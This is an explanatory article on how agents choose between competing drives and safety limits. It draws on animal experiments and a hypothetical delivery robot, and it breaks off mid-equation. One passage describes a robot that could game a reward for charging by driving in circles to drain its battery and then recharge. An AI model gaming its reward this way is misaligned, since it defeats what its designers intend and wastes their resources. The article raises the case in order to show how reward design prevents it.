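# How agents should arbitrate between competing drives and safety constraints

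## The problem of choosing what to do next

An agent, meaning an animal, robot or program that acts on its surroundings, usually has several things to attend to and one body to do them with. Action selection is the problem of choosing, moment by moment, which of its possible actions to carry out. Seth and Bryson (2009), in *Natural action selection, modeling*, describe it as deciding "what to do next", a problem for both animals and artificial agents. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, have worked on it for decades. Roboticists encountered it when they built mobile robots with more than one goal, and it has reappeared in machine learning, where engineers train agents to earn a high score while limiting the harm they do.

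### One body, several drives

*Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) introduces the problem with a zebra that is short of food and water and can see a predator nearby. It could graze, walk to the water hole, or stand still in the hope of escaping notice. All three options are sensible, but the zebra can do only one at a time.

Options conflict only when they make incompatible demands on the body. *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) states the general principle that a selection problem exists whenever two or more systems compete for a resource that cannot serve them all at once. In a robot, for example, the part that detects things to approach and the part that detects things to avoid must share one set of wheels. Other actions can be done together, as when people walk while chewing gum or some animals eat on the move.

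A *drive* is an internal tendency to pursue one kind of goal. Hunger, for example, is a drive to eat. A drive's *motivation level* is its strength at a given moment. Many drives serve to correct a *deficit*, the distance between a regulated quantity and its preferred level. If the preferred level for a car's fifty-litre tank is full, a car with ten litres has a deficit of forty. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* describes hunger as a nutrient state below the desirable one, which prompts actions that correct it.

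Motivation level can change while the deficit stays the same, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who passes a bakery and smells bread has a stronger urge to eat than a minute earlier but the same energy deficit. A zebra's fear of a predator hardly involves a deficit, since no internal store is running low. Drives compete for control of the body through their motivation levels, which depend on the surroundings as well as on internal stores.

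An agent has to turn these competing levels into one action, and the part or rule that does so is called an *arbiter*. Seth and Bryson list what an arbiter would need: inputs that carry the relevant internal and external cues, a way to calculate the urgency of each available action, a way to resolve conflicts by comparing urgencies, and outputs that allow the winning action and suppress the others.

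Some agents choose between competing drives with a central switch that receives a bid from every competitor. In others, each competitor inhibits all the rest directly, and the choice emerges from their mutual suppression. Redgrave and colleagues calculate that, with *n* competitors, direct inhibition takes *n*(*n* − 1) connections and a central switch takes 2*n*. Ten competitors would therefore need ninety connections with direct inhibition and twenty with a switch. They use this as one argument that a central switch suits the overall control of behaviour, and they propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, evolved as such a switch.

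### Buridan's ass

A donkey stands midway between a stack of hay and a pail of water, and is exactly as hungry as it is thirsty. It has no reason to prefer either, so it stays where it is and dies of hunger and thirst. The puzzle is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher who never wrote about this case. He did hold that a person must always choose the greater good, and that when two goods are judged equal, the will can only suspend judgement until circumstances change. Later writers added the donkey to mock the idea. Aristotle had already told much the same story about a man, and the Persian philosopher Al-Ghazali imagined someone looking at two equally good dates and thought it obvious that he would take one.

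The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave this problem a mathematical form in 1984. He considered decisions whose input varies continuously, such as a position or a level of thirst, but whose output must be one of a few separate options. Under fairly general assumptions, he argued, no mechanism can guarantee such a decision within a fixed time, because some input will always leave it undecided when the time runs out. Digital circuits have this problem in practice, but engineers tolerate it because the chance that a circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time.

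A deadlock between equal drives is mostly a curiosity, since a little noise breaks it. *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues, 2015) simulates an animal that moves between food and water. The model has no randomness, so two equal deficits would have frozen the animal at the start. The simulation instead began with slightly unequal deficits, 10 and 10.1 in the illustrated run.

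The more serious trouble starts once the donkey has moved. Say it goes to the hay and takes a mouthful. It is now a little less hungry than it is thirsty, so it crosses to the pail and takes a sip, which leaves it a little less thirsty than hungry, and it walks back. At every step the donkey serves its strongest need, and it spends nearly all its time on the path. (Real animals have since stood in roughly this position: *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* uses a "Buridan's assay" with hungry and thirsty mice.)

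### Dithering, lock-out and time-sharing

A *bout* is an unbroken run of one activity, such as twenty minutes of washing up. Much of what an observer can learn about an arbiter comes from how long bouts last and what ends them.

The donkey on the path is *dithering*, which means switching so often that the losses from switching cancel out the gains. According to Redgrave and colleagues, the activity that wins begins to satisfy its own need, so its urgency drops just below that of a close rival. The rival takes over, and the same thing happens in reverse. People who build artificial agents have found this pattern independently. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) describes an agent that always picks its strongest motive (a need paired with a plan for meeting it) and calls the resulting risk of cycling "motive fluttering".

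The usual remedy is *persistence*, or hysteresis, which is a tendency to continue an activity after another need has become stronger. A household thermostat, for example, lets the room cool a little below the set temperature before it restarts the boiler, so that it doesn't click on and off every few seconds.

Too much persistence produces *lock-out*, in which the current activity suppresses its rivals and another need goes unmet even though it has become more urgent. A common example is someone absorbed in a video game who has not eaten since breakfast. Ethologists use "lock-on" and "lock-out" in different senses, sometimes for an animal's sticking with its current activity, which is often useful, and sometimes for the exclusion of a rival activity. Here, "lock-out" always means the harmful case, and "persistence" covers the useful one.

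In *time-sharing*, a dominant activity periodically gives way to a weaker one and then resumes, which can look like dithering. Somebody writing against a deadline who gets up every hour to stretch is time-sharing, provided that the writing remains more pressing throughout. In ordinary turn-taking, by contrast, each activity waits until its own need is the greater. Tyrrell describes time-sharing as gaps in a dominant behaviour that ought to have filled the whole period. The gaps may be worth having, since a short break can easily meet a small need before it grows.

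### A delivery robot

A wheeled robot that carries parcels along city pavements, for example, must deliver the parcels, return to a dock to charge its battery, and avoid hurting people. It must also stay close to the behaviour it learned in training, because that is the behaviour its engineers have tested.

Charging is most like an animal's need, because its deficit grows while the robot works and shrinks at the dock. Delivery is similar if the backlog of parcels counts as a deficit, though the backlog depends on customers, not on the robot's internal state. Avoiding injury is a different kind of drive, because driving carefully in the morning doesn't reduce the need to drive carefully in the afternoon. Staying close to trained behaviour has no natural stopping point either, and it can conflict with any of the other three, as when the only way round a blocked pavement is a manoeuvre the robot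 has never performed.

Often the demands agree, as when a robot rolls slowly down a familiar street to its next customer. The robot needs an arbiter when they conflict, because it can make only one movement at a time. For example, it may have 15 per cent of its charge left, two parcels aboard and a crowd outside a school between it and the dock.

### What a learned agent is

Engineers can write an arbiter by hand, as a set of rules or a table of priorities, or they can train one. A learned agent's behaviour comes mainly from training, which produces a *policy*, a rule that maps the present situation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. A policy may have no part labelled "hunger" or "caution", and the arbitration may be spread across millions of numerical settings that no engineer chose individually.

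Training needs a measure of success. The *task reward* is the number that the agent's training works to raise, for instance ten points for each parcel delivered. What matters is the reward over the whole future, which includes the consequences of ending up in a good or bad position. Tyrrell gives a small worked case, with genetic fitness in the place of reward. An animal can do X or Y. X leads with probability 0.7 to a state worth 12, and with probability 0.3 to a state worth 3. Y leads to the same two states with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The expected values are

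X: 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 = 9.3

Y: 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6

and X is the better choice. The animal's present state is therefore worth 9.3, provided that it chooses well, and that figure can go into the same sum for the moment before. By stepping backwards like this from the end of the animal's life, one can work out the best action for every state at every moment. The result is an optimal policy, and in principle it settles all the arbitration at once, with no separate drives.

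The calculation is infeasible for any realistic problem. Tyrrell's simulated world had 14 sub-problems, 35 actions and far too many states to enumerate. Its animals had no fixed lifespan, and nobody could state the transition probabilities accurately. An agent can instead learn by trying actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to more reward.

Tyrrell points out that an animal that uses trial and error to learn how to respond to an approaching predator will usually die on the first trial. A delivery robot that learns this way would survive its mistakes but could kill a pedestrian. Engineers therefore often track a *cost*, a number that measures harm or violations separately from the reward. The robot might incur a cost of 1 whenever it touches a person and 0 otherwise. A *safety constraint* is a limit on harm that is meant to hold no matter how much reward the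 task offers, and it is often written as a limit on total cost. The robot can also do much of its learning in simulation, or from recordings of people driving it by remote control, where no one gets hurt.

The *training distribution* is the range of situations and actions the agent met in training, and how often each occurred. If the robot trained only in summer, icy pavements lie outside it, so good results in July are weak evidence of how the robot will perform in January. A *reference policy* is an earlier or demonstrated way of behaving used as a standard of comparison, such as a first version of the robot that copied its human drivers. Engineers may then train a second version for speed and penalise it for acting unlike the first. This penalty measures unfamiliarity rather than danger, so it could penalise the robot for swerving hard to miss a child but not for carrying on at its usual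 speed.

### Why the obvious rules fail

Marshall and colleagues note that if an animal can switch between two activities without penalty, always serving the stronger motivation is provably optimal. This strategy makes the two motivations equal, then keeps them equal by alternating rapidly. It works poorly when the activities are far apart, because each switch takes travel time. Suppose that the robot's dock is four minutes from its delivery area. If the robot switches after each minute of useful work, only 20 per cent of its time is productive, compared with 80 per cent if it works for sixteen minutes each time.

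By that arithmetic, longer bouts always increase the share, and three-hour bouts would bring it to about 98 per cent, but the last few points add little and the robot may by then be on a pavement with a flat battery. Longer bouts reduce the waste of switching but leave other needs neglected for longer. The right balance depends on the length of the journey and how fast the neglected need grows, so no fixed bout length suits every street.

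A safety limit does not belong on the same scale as an agent's drives, because a strong enough need could then outweigh it. This happens in animals. *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* reports an experiment in which fruit flies could reach yeast only by crossing a zone that gave electric shocks. Flies starved for 24 hours spent more of the five-minute trial in the shock and food zones than either fed flies or starved flies with no food to reach. Crossing is probably worthwhile for a starving fly, since it bears the shock and also gets the food. But if a robot hurries through a crowd because its parcels are late and knocks someone down, that person is harmed and gains nothing.

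A response to danger also has to start faster than a switch between other activities. Redgrave and colleagues generally want some persistence in the current activity, but they expect even a fairly weak threat to interrupt an animal's eating or drinking at once. Similarly, a reluctance to switch tasks saves the robot trips between the parcels and the dock, but it would make the robot stop late if it also applied to braking.

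## How animals divide their time between conflicting needs

Every wild animal has to divide its time between needs, and those alive today descend from animals that managed it well enough to breed. Their behaviour is therefore a useful but rough standard for judging an artificial arbiter. But observers can't watch an animal's arbiter directly. They see a bird eat and then drink, and have to work out whether thirst had become stronger than hunger or hunger had only temporarily stopped suppressing drinking.

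### The interruption test

McFarland and Lloyd, in *Time-shared feeding and drinking* (1973), tried to distinguish between these two explanations in Barbary doves. The birds were hungry and thirsty and had learned to work for food and water, but could not get both at once. The experimenters interrupted a bird, withheld both rewards for a shorter or longer time, and noted which one it went to first afterwards.

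After a short interruption, the doves tended to resume what they had been doing. After a long one, they tended to go to the dominant activity, even if they had been doing the other when interrupted. If a mainly hungry bird stops eating to drink and the experimenters cut its drinking short, it is still thirsty and gets no food during the interruption. If it had gone to drink because thirst had become stronger than hunger, thirst should still be stronger afterward, and the bird should return to the water. A return to food suggests that hunger was stronger all along and had set a limited time for drinking, which ran out during the interruption. McFarland and Lloyd concluded that the doves were time-sharing.

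Later modellers reproduced this result in other ways. In Ludlow's 1976 model, the current activity inhibits its rivals, and in Houston and Sumida's 1985 model, an activity strengthens its own motivation. According to Marshall and colleagues, both models explain the data on what animals do after interruptions of different lengths, and they are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Neither requires a dominant drive that controls when other activities can occur. If drinking temporarily boosts the urge to drink, for instance, the boost could last through a short interruption but fade during a long one, after which the animal would act on the stronger underlying need. So the doves' behaviour is consistent with time-sharing but doesn't prove it.

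The test is still worth running on a machine. An evaluator could pause the delivery robot on its way to the dock, for ten seconds in one trial and ten minutes in another, without letting the battery charge or new parcels arrive. If the robot continues to the dock after the short pause but returns to its deliveries after the long one, something other than charge and backlog was keeping it on course, and that influence fades within minutes.

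### Hungry and thirsty mice

*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* reports a much more detailed experiment, in mice. A team at Stanford University recorded hundreds of choices per session and, in some sessions, the brain activity that preceded them. The researchers restricted the mice's food and water, then held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts within equally easy reach. One spout gave water and the other a salted liquid food. One odour meant that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which it received a drop of, about five microlitres. On a third of trials, a different odour meant that neither was available. The session continued until the mouse had had enough of both.

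The team salted the liquid food so that it wouldn't relieve thirst as well as hunger. Mice drink the unsalted version even when they aren't hungry. The salt itself might have caused switches to water by making the mice thirsty, but the team checked for this and found no relation between how much a mouse ate in one bout and how much it drank in the next.

The researchers compared the mice's choices between food and water with three simple strategies. Under a strict hierarchy of needs, a mouse would fill up on one and then turn to the other. If it always served the larger need, it would alternate regularly, with some delay because food and water take time to have an effect. Under the third strategy, it would choose at random until it was full. Across 22 sessions with 15 mice, none of these strategies matched the animals' behavior. The mice made long runs of the same choice and then switched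 abruptly, several times in a session.

The lengths of these bouts fitted a process in which each choice has the same chance of being the last. The best estimate of that chance was 0.061, so an average bout lasted 1/0.061, or about 16 choices. A bout that has lasted thirty choices is no more likely to end at the next one than a bout that has lasted three. A mouse that counted its drops, or left when a need fell below some threshold, would not behave this way.

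Needs did influence the choices. The researchers measured a mouse's thirst at any moment by how much more water it went on to drink before it stopped, and its hunger in the same way. They put the difference on a scale from −1 (hungry) to +1 (thirsty). The probability of choosing water rose by about 0.43 per unit on this scale. If a mouse with balanced needs chooses food and water equally often, a mouse at +0.5 would still choose food on more than a quarter of trials, which would look like time-sharing to an observer.

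A mouse's previous choice predicted its next one much better than its needs did. When needs were roughly balanced, between −0.25 and +0.25 on the scale, mice repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Even when the other need was much stronger, they generally did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The scale is imperfect because it infers need from later behaviour, and a mouse may stop drinking for reasons other than having enough water. But a modest error in the scale could hardly account for such strong persistence.

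Restraining a mouse with a spout on either side of its tongue is unnatural, and the team also tested mice that could move freely. To collect each reward, these mice had to press a lever at one wall of a chamber and run diagonally across, passing through the middle every time. They could have switched between food and water at each crossing, but they still ate and drank in long bouts and switched at irregular intervals.

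### Making a mouse thirsty with light

If needs affect how likely a choice is without determining it, a sudden increase in thirst should change what a mouse does only some of the time. The researchers tested this with optogenetics, which makes selected neurons respond to light. For ten seconds at a time, they switched on neurons that normally become active when the body's fluids are too concentrated.

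Hungry mice that had been choosing food moved to water during some of these bursts and ignored others. Mice that had eaten and drunk their fill also began to drink during some bursts but not others. The rewards collected beforehand did not explain the difference. When a burst produced drinking, the drinking continued for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

Only two mice were in each version of the test, although between them they received 63 bursts when sated and 69 when hungry. This is weak evidence of how mice differ from one another, but it is better evidence that one mouse can respond differently to the same burst, because each mouse was tested many times. A robot's engineers could run a similar test by giving the robot a false battery reading for ten seconds in the middle of a delivery, to learn how strongly the reading affects its choice and how long the effect lasts.

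### Brain activity before the choice

The team recorded from seven mice with four thin probes inserted at the same time. The probes passed through parts of the frontal cortex, basal ganglia, hypothalamus and midbrain, among other regions. In one session, the team recorded 996 neurons. The most informative period was the last second before each odour, when the mouse could not know whether or when an offer would come.

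In that second, about 20 per cent of the neurons carried information about what the mouse would choose. Their combined activity predicted the choice with high accuracy. It did so about equally well after unrewarded and rewarded trials, so the activity did not just reflect the last reward. Small movements of the face and body also predicted the choice, but less well.

The prediction failed just before a switch. The researchers had drawn a line through the space of brain activity, from the average state before food choices to the average state before water choices. For most of a bout, the activity stayed near one end of this line, with some fluctuation. Before a switch, it was often near the middle, and its distance from the middle was by itself somewhat predictive of a switch.

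No single brain region appeared to control the switches between goals. These results don't refute Redgrave and colleagues' proposal that the basal ganglia act as a central switch, because the probes sampled a small fraction of the brain and could have missed a controller there. They are still discouraging for anyone hoping to find the arbiter inside a trained network, because the mouse's current goal showed up in a fifth of the recorded neurons, most of which also responded to other things, such as the odour.

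### A landscape shaped by needs

The researchers summarised this in a model borrowed from the physics of molecules. In the model, a ball sits on a surface with two wells, one for food and one for water. The ball's position represents the state of the mouse's need-related brain activity. If the ball is in the water well when an offer comes, the mouse drinks. Hunger and thirst set the depths of the wells, so each drop of water makes the water well slightly shallower. When the ball is in the region outside the wells, the mouse seeks neither food nor water.

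Two things move the ball:

change in position = −*a* × slope of the surface + *b* × random noise

The first term pulls it towards the bottom of whichever well it is in. The second pushes it in random directions, and occasionally a series of pushes carries it over the ridge into the other well. The number *a* sets how strongly the slope pulls, and *b* sets the strength of the random pushes. A third number weights hunger and thirst against the animal's other needs. The researchers fitted these three numbers to the mice's choices and kept them fixed.

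In this model, hunger and thirst each change the shape of the surface, and so the odds of where the ball will be, rather than competing directly at the moment of choice. This solves Buridan's problem because, when a mouse's needs are equal, the ball is usually in one well or the other before any offer arrives. If it sits exactly on the ridge, noise soon pushes it off. The model also predicts that a mouse with unchanged needs will be more likely to switch the longer it waits between choices, because the ball has had more time to move around. The mice did switch more after longer waits, though the match with the model was fairly loose.

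The team ran 128 simulated copies of its 22 sessions, and these reproduced the mice's bout lengths and the influence of need on choice. This is only moderate support for the model, because the three numbers came from the same choices. The model's predictions about the brain are a harder test. It predicts that activity should cross quickly between the two states, since the slope pulls the ball down once it is over the ridge, and the recordings showed this. It also predicts that artificial thirst should shift brain activity on some occasions but not others, even when there is nothing to drink. This happened in two mice that received bursts of light with the spouts out of reach. An alternative model, in which something outside the system forces each switch, fitted the recordings worse.

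The model can fail in two ways, depending on the balance between *a* and *b*. If the noise is too strong relative to the slope, the ball constantly hops between wells, which is dithering if switching carries a penalty. If the noise is too weak, the ball does not leave its well on its own, which is lock-out. Because the same mechanism produces both failures, a designer who raises one parameter to reduce dithering moves the system towards lock-out. The researchers suggest that disorganised behaviour in schizophrenia might resemble the high-noise case and that restricted, repetitive behaviour in autism might resemble the low-noise case, but they did not test either idea.

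Even a well-balanced version sometimes produces long bouts. If each choice has a 6.1 per cent chance of ending the bout, about 4 per cent of bouts will last more than fifty choices. A mouse that drinks fifty tiny drops before it eats again comes to no harm. A robot that used this rule to decide when to charge would sooner or later make a long run of deliveries by chance and stop on a pavement with an empty battery. It would need a separate rule that sends it to the dock at some minimum charge.

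### Flies that groom, feed and court

Hunger and thirst are similar needs, but animals may rank more dissimilar activities in a fixed order. Ladd and Simpson (2025) tested this idea in fruit flies in *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*. They used psychologist Abraham Maslow's 1943 theory as their framework, which ranks human needs from the physiological up to self-actualisation and implies that people attend to them in that order.

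The researchers gave male flies reasons to do two things at once. To make a fly groom, they shook it in a chamber with yellow dust. To make it feed, they starved it, usually for 24 hours, and put a plug of food in front of it. To make it court, they added a virgin female, which they left clean because males did not court dusty ones. They filmed each fly and recorded its behavior in each frame of the first five minutes. In another test, they gave the flies all three reasons at once.

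Dusty flies usually groomed first. But they would feed if they were hungry enough, and court if a suitable female was there, so grooming had no absolute priority. The flies alternated between activities in short bouts while both needs were still unsatisfied.

The flies could switch between feeding and grooming with almost no time or effort, so their short bouts wasted little and were probably not dithering. The wells that held them were 15.6 millimetres across, with a food plug 7 millimetres wide in the centre, so a fly was never much more than 4 millimetres from the food, and it could groom wherever it stood. The experiment doesn't show what the flies would do if the food were a long walk away.

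The study also can't show whether the flies were time-sharing. That would require knowing how strong each drive was at a given second, which is hard to infer from behaviour alone. With ten flies in each of the main comparisons and five minutes of film, the study also doesn't show what happens as a need nears satisfaction. It does count against a fixed order among these three activities, because a few clear exceptions are enough evidence against one.

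Ladd and Simpson also looked for a part of the fly's nervous system that affects choices in general. They switched seven groups of neurons on or off and tested the flies in all three pairings. No group affected every decision. They tested only candidates from earlier research, so a general arbiter could exist elsewhere. Still, the result fits the mouse recordings, which also showed no single controller.

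All three activities benefit the fly, which limits how far the result applies to a robot. It supports letting a robot reorder deliveries and charging as circumstances change, but it is no reason to let either take priority over a limit on harm.

### Hunger, mating and company

Whether a need wins can depend on whether the animal can act on it. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) put a receptive female into a male mouse's home cage for twenty minutes and recorded his behaviour second by second. They tested the same 16 males when well fed, after 18 hours without food and after 48 hours without food. They also tested the males when well fed but artificially hungry, using light to stimulate neurons that normally drive feeding.

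When food was in the cage, hungrier males spent less time mating. Without food, hunger made no difference, and a male that had not eaten for two days spent about as long mating as a well-fed one. His energy deficit was the same in both cases, but he could reduce it only when food was present. An arbiter that simply ranked deficits would have made him search the empty cage for food.

Males also ate less when a female was present, however hungry they were, and the more time they spent mating, the less they ate. After the researchers removed her, the males made up for the delayed meal by eating more than they did at the same stage of a session without a visitor. A male intruder did not reduce residents' eating, although hungry residents were less aggressive towards him, especially when there was food in the cage. Because the effect of company depended on the type of visitor, a single weight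 for "social contact" would not capture it.

Females ate less in a male's empty cage than in their own, and less still when he was there. Their need for food was the same in each case, but their surroundings inhibited them from eating.

When the researchers kept the artificial hunger stimulation on during the visit, males spent less time mating than in any other condition, including after 48 hours without food, and their usual sequences of behaviour changed the most. The stimulated neurons normally become less active when food appears, but the light kept them active. An arbiter that works correctly can still neglect a need if one of its inputs is stuck on high. A robot with a faulty battery gauge would have the same problem, and an evaluator who watched only its movements might well blame the arbiter.

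Artificial hunger does not fully reproduce real hunger, however. Females that had gone 48 hours without food became less receptive to males, but females with artificial hunger did not. A long fast also changes blood sugar, several hormones and the weight of the muscles and liver, and any of these might explain the difference. Because the researchers imposed both real and artificial hunger on the same animals, the experiment can show that each shifts behaviour, but not which effects of a two-day fast are responsible.

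The comparison with and without food suggests testing the delivery robot by closing its dock for an hour when its battery is low but not critical. With a good arbiter, the robot would carry on with nearby deliveries and try the dock again later, as the mice turned to mating when there was no food. Waiting at the closed dock because charging is still its largest need would be a sign of a poor arbiter.

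### A reward that comes with a shock

In the experiments described so far, the animals chose between two attractive things. *A Corticothalamic Circuit Trades off Speed for Safety during Decision-Making under Motivational Conflict* (Choi, Husić and colleagues, 2022) studied mice that faced a reward and a danger in the same place. Thirsty mice learned to run along a 120-centimetre track to a small drop of sugar water. The researchers then electrified the floor around the reward, with a mild current at first and a stronger one on later days. Each trial ended when the mouse had drunk the sugar water or after two minutes.

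The mice now ran back and forth on the track, pausing between runs, which an observer who counted only changes of direction would call dithering. One plausible reason is that the reward attracts a mouse from anywhere on the track, while its fear of the shock grows sharply as it gets close to the shock. The mouse would then advance until attraction and fear were about equal, retreat, feel safer and set off again.

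The researchers concentrated on the pauses, each of which ended in a run towards the reward or away from it. They analysed these decisions with a model in which evidence for each option builds up steadily, and the first option to reach a threshold wins. The starting level varies at random between 0 and some value *A*, so it is *A*/2 on average. With the threshold at *b*, the average distance left to cover is

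caution = *b* − *A*/2

For example, if the threshold is 3 and starting levels range from 0 to 1, caution is 2.5. If evidence grows by 5 units a second, the decision takes about 0.5 seconds. Raising the threshold to 4 increases caution to 3.5, and the decision takes 0.7 seconds. The extra time makes a random head start matter less, so the option with better evidence is chosen more often.

By this analysis, the mice became more cautious when danger was close, giving up speed for a safer choice. The researchers traced the change to the paraventricular thalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and to the input it receives from the frontal cortex. In another group of mice, they used light to silence this input only when the animals were within 8 centimetres of the goal, and compared the same animals with the light on and off. This comparison supports a causal role for the pathway, which recordings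 alone could not have done.

This kind of caution differs from a safety constraint because enough thirst or sugar might still have led the mice to risk the shock, even though they approached it more slowly. A robot could copy just one part of this behavior by requiring more evidence that the way is clear when it is near people than when it is on an empty street. An evaluator who sees it hesitate in front of a crowd should then check whether the pauses lead to better decisions before counting them as a fault.

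### Whether the animals choose well

The Stanford mice are a good reason to doubt that whatever an animal does is optimal, even though evolution has had a long time to shape its behavior. Always serving the larger need is optimal when switching takes no time or effort, and these mice could change spouts with a small movement of the tongue. They still stayed with one spout for about 16 choices at a time.

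Persisting with one need did the mice little harm, because they could go on until they were full. Marshall and colleagues score an animal by adding the squares of its food and water deficits, so one large deficit counts as worse than two moderate ones. Suppose a mouse starts 20 drops short of both food and water and takes 16 drops. If it alternates, both deficits fall to 12 and its score is 144 + 144 = 288. If it takes only food, its deficits are 4 and 20 and its score is 16 + 400 = 416, which is worse. But after another 16 drops, all of them water, the mouse that began with food has deficits of 4 and 4, the same as a mouse that alternated throughout. Persistence would have done more harm if the session had been likely to end at any moment.

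The most likely explanation is that mice evolved where food and water are some distance apart, so sticking with one saves travel. There is some evidence that animals adjust to travel distance. Marshall and colleagues cite experiments on various species in which moving food sources further apart led to longer visits and less switching. But animals may not adjust fully, and laboratory mice may keep habits suited to longer distances. Switching goals may also take effort in the brain that an observer can't see, in which case the mice were doing better than the calculation suggests.

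Judging behaviour by this sum also assumes that only deficits matter. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and by that measure a starving male mouse that mates before he eats may be choosing well, even though he scores badly on deficits. Neither measure would suit a delivery company, which cares about parcels, batteries and pedestrians' safety in proportions that no animal evolved to get right.

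## Giving each demand a scale and deciding which may be traded

An arbiter can compare demands only after a designer has put numbers on them. A low battery, a late parcel and a bruised ankle have no common unit, and they get worse in different ways. Some may not belong on a common scale.

### Sorting the demands

Tyrrell classifies the demands on an animal partly by whether they are homeostatic, whether they arise inside or outside the animal, and whether they are prescriptive or proscriptive. A homeostatic demand is to keep a quantity, such as temperature, within bounds. A prescriptive demand is to do something, such as find food, while a proscriptive demand is to avoid doing something, such as walking towards a cliff edge.

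Some stimuli, which Tyrrell calls indeterminate, are not clearly internal or external. For example, an animal that mustn't get lost has to respond to how uncertain it is about its own position. It can't see this uncertainty in the landscape, but the uncertainty falls when it recognises a landmark.

The delivery robot's four demands fit the scheme fairly well:

| Demand | Homeostatic | Where it arises | Type |
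|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the battery charged | Yes | Inside | Prescriptive |
| Deliver parcels | Only if the backlog counts as a deficit | Outside | Prescriptive |
| Avoid hurting people | No | Outside | Proscriptive |
| Stay close to trained behaviour | No | Indeterminate | Mostly proscriptive |

The demand to stay close to trained behaviour is indeterminate because it depends on how the current street compares with the streets the robot trained on. It is mostly but not entirely proscriptive, because a penalty for departing from the reference policy also pulls the robot towards what that policy would have done.

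How a designer should build in a demand depends on its type. A person standing in front of the robot rules out driving forward, but the robot can still choose between turning left, turning right and waiting based on its delivery schedule. If the designer instead made "avoid people" an activity that takes turns with "deliver parcels", the robot would avoid people only while that activity controlled the wheels.

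### Squaring the deficit

The simplest penalty for a homeostatic demand is the deficit itself. Modellers often use its square, as Marshall and colleagues did for food and water. If an animal is 8 units short of food and 2 units short of water, its total penalty is

8² + 2² = 68

One unit of food reduces this to 7² + 2² = 53, which saves 15. One unit of water reduces it to 8² + 1² = 65, which saves only 3. With a linear penalty either unit would save exactly 1, and the animal would have no reason to prefer food. In general, the first unit of relief from a deficit *d* saves

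*d*² − (*d* − 1)² = 2*d* − 1

so the value of relief rises steadily with the deficit.

The harm from a small deficit is likely to grow roughly with the square of its size, because harm is lowest at the preferred level and most smooth curves resemble a parabola near their lowest point. Further away, the resemblance can fail. A robot works about as well at 20 per cent charge as at 60 but stops altogether at zero, and a parabola can't represent such a sudden change. A minimum-charge rule handles it better than a steeper curve would.

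Squared deficits also depend on the units used. A robot that is 85 percentage points short of a full charge and has two parcels waiting would compare 85² = 7,225 with 2² = 4, and would charge while the parcels waited. If its engineers recorded charge as a fraction, it would compare 0.72 with 4 and deliver the parcels despite its low battery. One remedy is to divide each deficit by the largest one the operator will accept. If those limits are 80 points and ten parcels, the squares become about 1.13 and 0.04. The operator still has to set the limits by judging what matters, because the formula doesn't determine them.

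Squaring the distance from a target penalises excess as well as shortage. This is right for body water, since an animal can drink too much, but wrong for a company's deliveries, where more is better. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built a set of simulated environments around this difference. In these environments, bounded objectives have a target range, and open-ended ones have diminishing returns, so each further unit adds value, but less than the one before.

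### Need and opportunity

A drive's motivation level depends on both the deficit and what is within reach. For charging, a robot's need for charge and its closeness to a dock can each be scored from 0 to 1. If the arbiter adds the two scores, a fully charged robot beside a dock (0 + 1 = 1) would have a stronger drive to charge than a nearly flat robot with no dock in sight (0.9 + 0 = 0.9).

Multiplying corrects this, because the full robot now scores 0 × 1 = 0. But the nearly flat robot also scores 0, so it has no drive to look for a dock. Multiplication suits an animal for which searching is pointless, such as Burnett and colleagues' mice in a cage without food, but it would be fatal for a hungry mouse in a field.

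Girard, Filliat and colleagues, in *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, combine the two operations. They simulated an animal whose control system imitates the rat's basal ganglia. It has to collect food in one kind of place and digest it in another, and it scores 36 possible directions of travel. For each direction, the score multiplies the need for each resource by a measure of how close that resource is, and then adds the products together. Another part of the score favours unexplored ground, with the weight

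0.25 + 0.05 × need × (1 − closeness)

plus a matching term for the other resource. When food is near, the second part almost vanishes. When food is far off or out of sight, hunger increases the urge to search. The increase is small beside the constant 0.25, so this animal explores a good deal even when it is full.

The formula for digestion shows that an opportunity can lie inside the body. With usable energy *E* and undigested food *F*, both between 0 and 1, the motivation to digest is

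(1 − *E*) × √(1 − (1 − *F*)²)

When energy and the food store are both at half, this comes to 0.5 × √0.75, or about 0.43. With no food it is zero, however little energy remains, so the animal doesn't travel to a digesting place when it has nothing to digest.

Girard and colleagues also varied opportunity while need stayed the same. The left arm of a T-junction led to food, and the right arm to both food and a place to digest it. The simulated animal was half short of each. It went right in 12 of 15 runs when the arms were equally long, in 11 when the right arm was one and a half times as long, and in 7 when it was twice as long. The formula predicts a decline, though with so few runs, chance could explain much of the one observed.

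### Reward as the relief of a deficit

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a reward, and a deficit can supply one. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed this idea as *homeostatic reinforcement learning*. They measure how far the body is from its preferred state with a single number, *D*, and define the reward for each step as the reduction in that number:

reward = *D* before − *D* after

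*D* can take various forms. If it is the sum of squares, the animal above starts at *D* = 68, and its first unit of food earns a reward of 15. The next earns 13, then 11, and the eighth earns 1. A ninth unit would take the animal past its preferred level and earn −1. Because the reward for eating shrinks as the animal fills up and then turns negative, no separate rule is needed about when to stop.

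This definition also prevents the robot from gaining reward by draining its battery and recharging it. If engineers gave the robot a point for every percentage point of charge it gained, it could drive in circles to drain the battery, then recharge to collect more points. Under homeostatic reward, the penalty for draining cancels the reward for recharging. For example, a deficit that grows from 0 to 8 and shrinks back to 0 brings −64 and then +64.

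Most learning agents also discount the future, which means that they multiply a reward *t* steps away by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Adding up the discounted rewards and collecting the terms gives

total = *D*₀ − (1 − γ) × (*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

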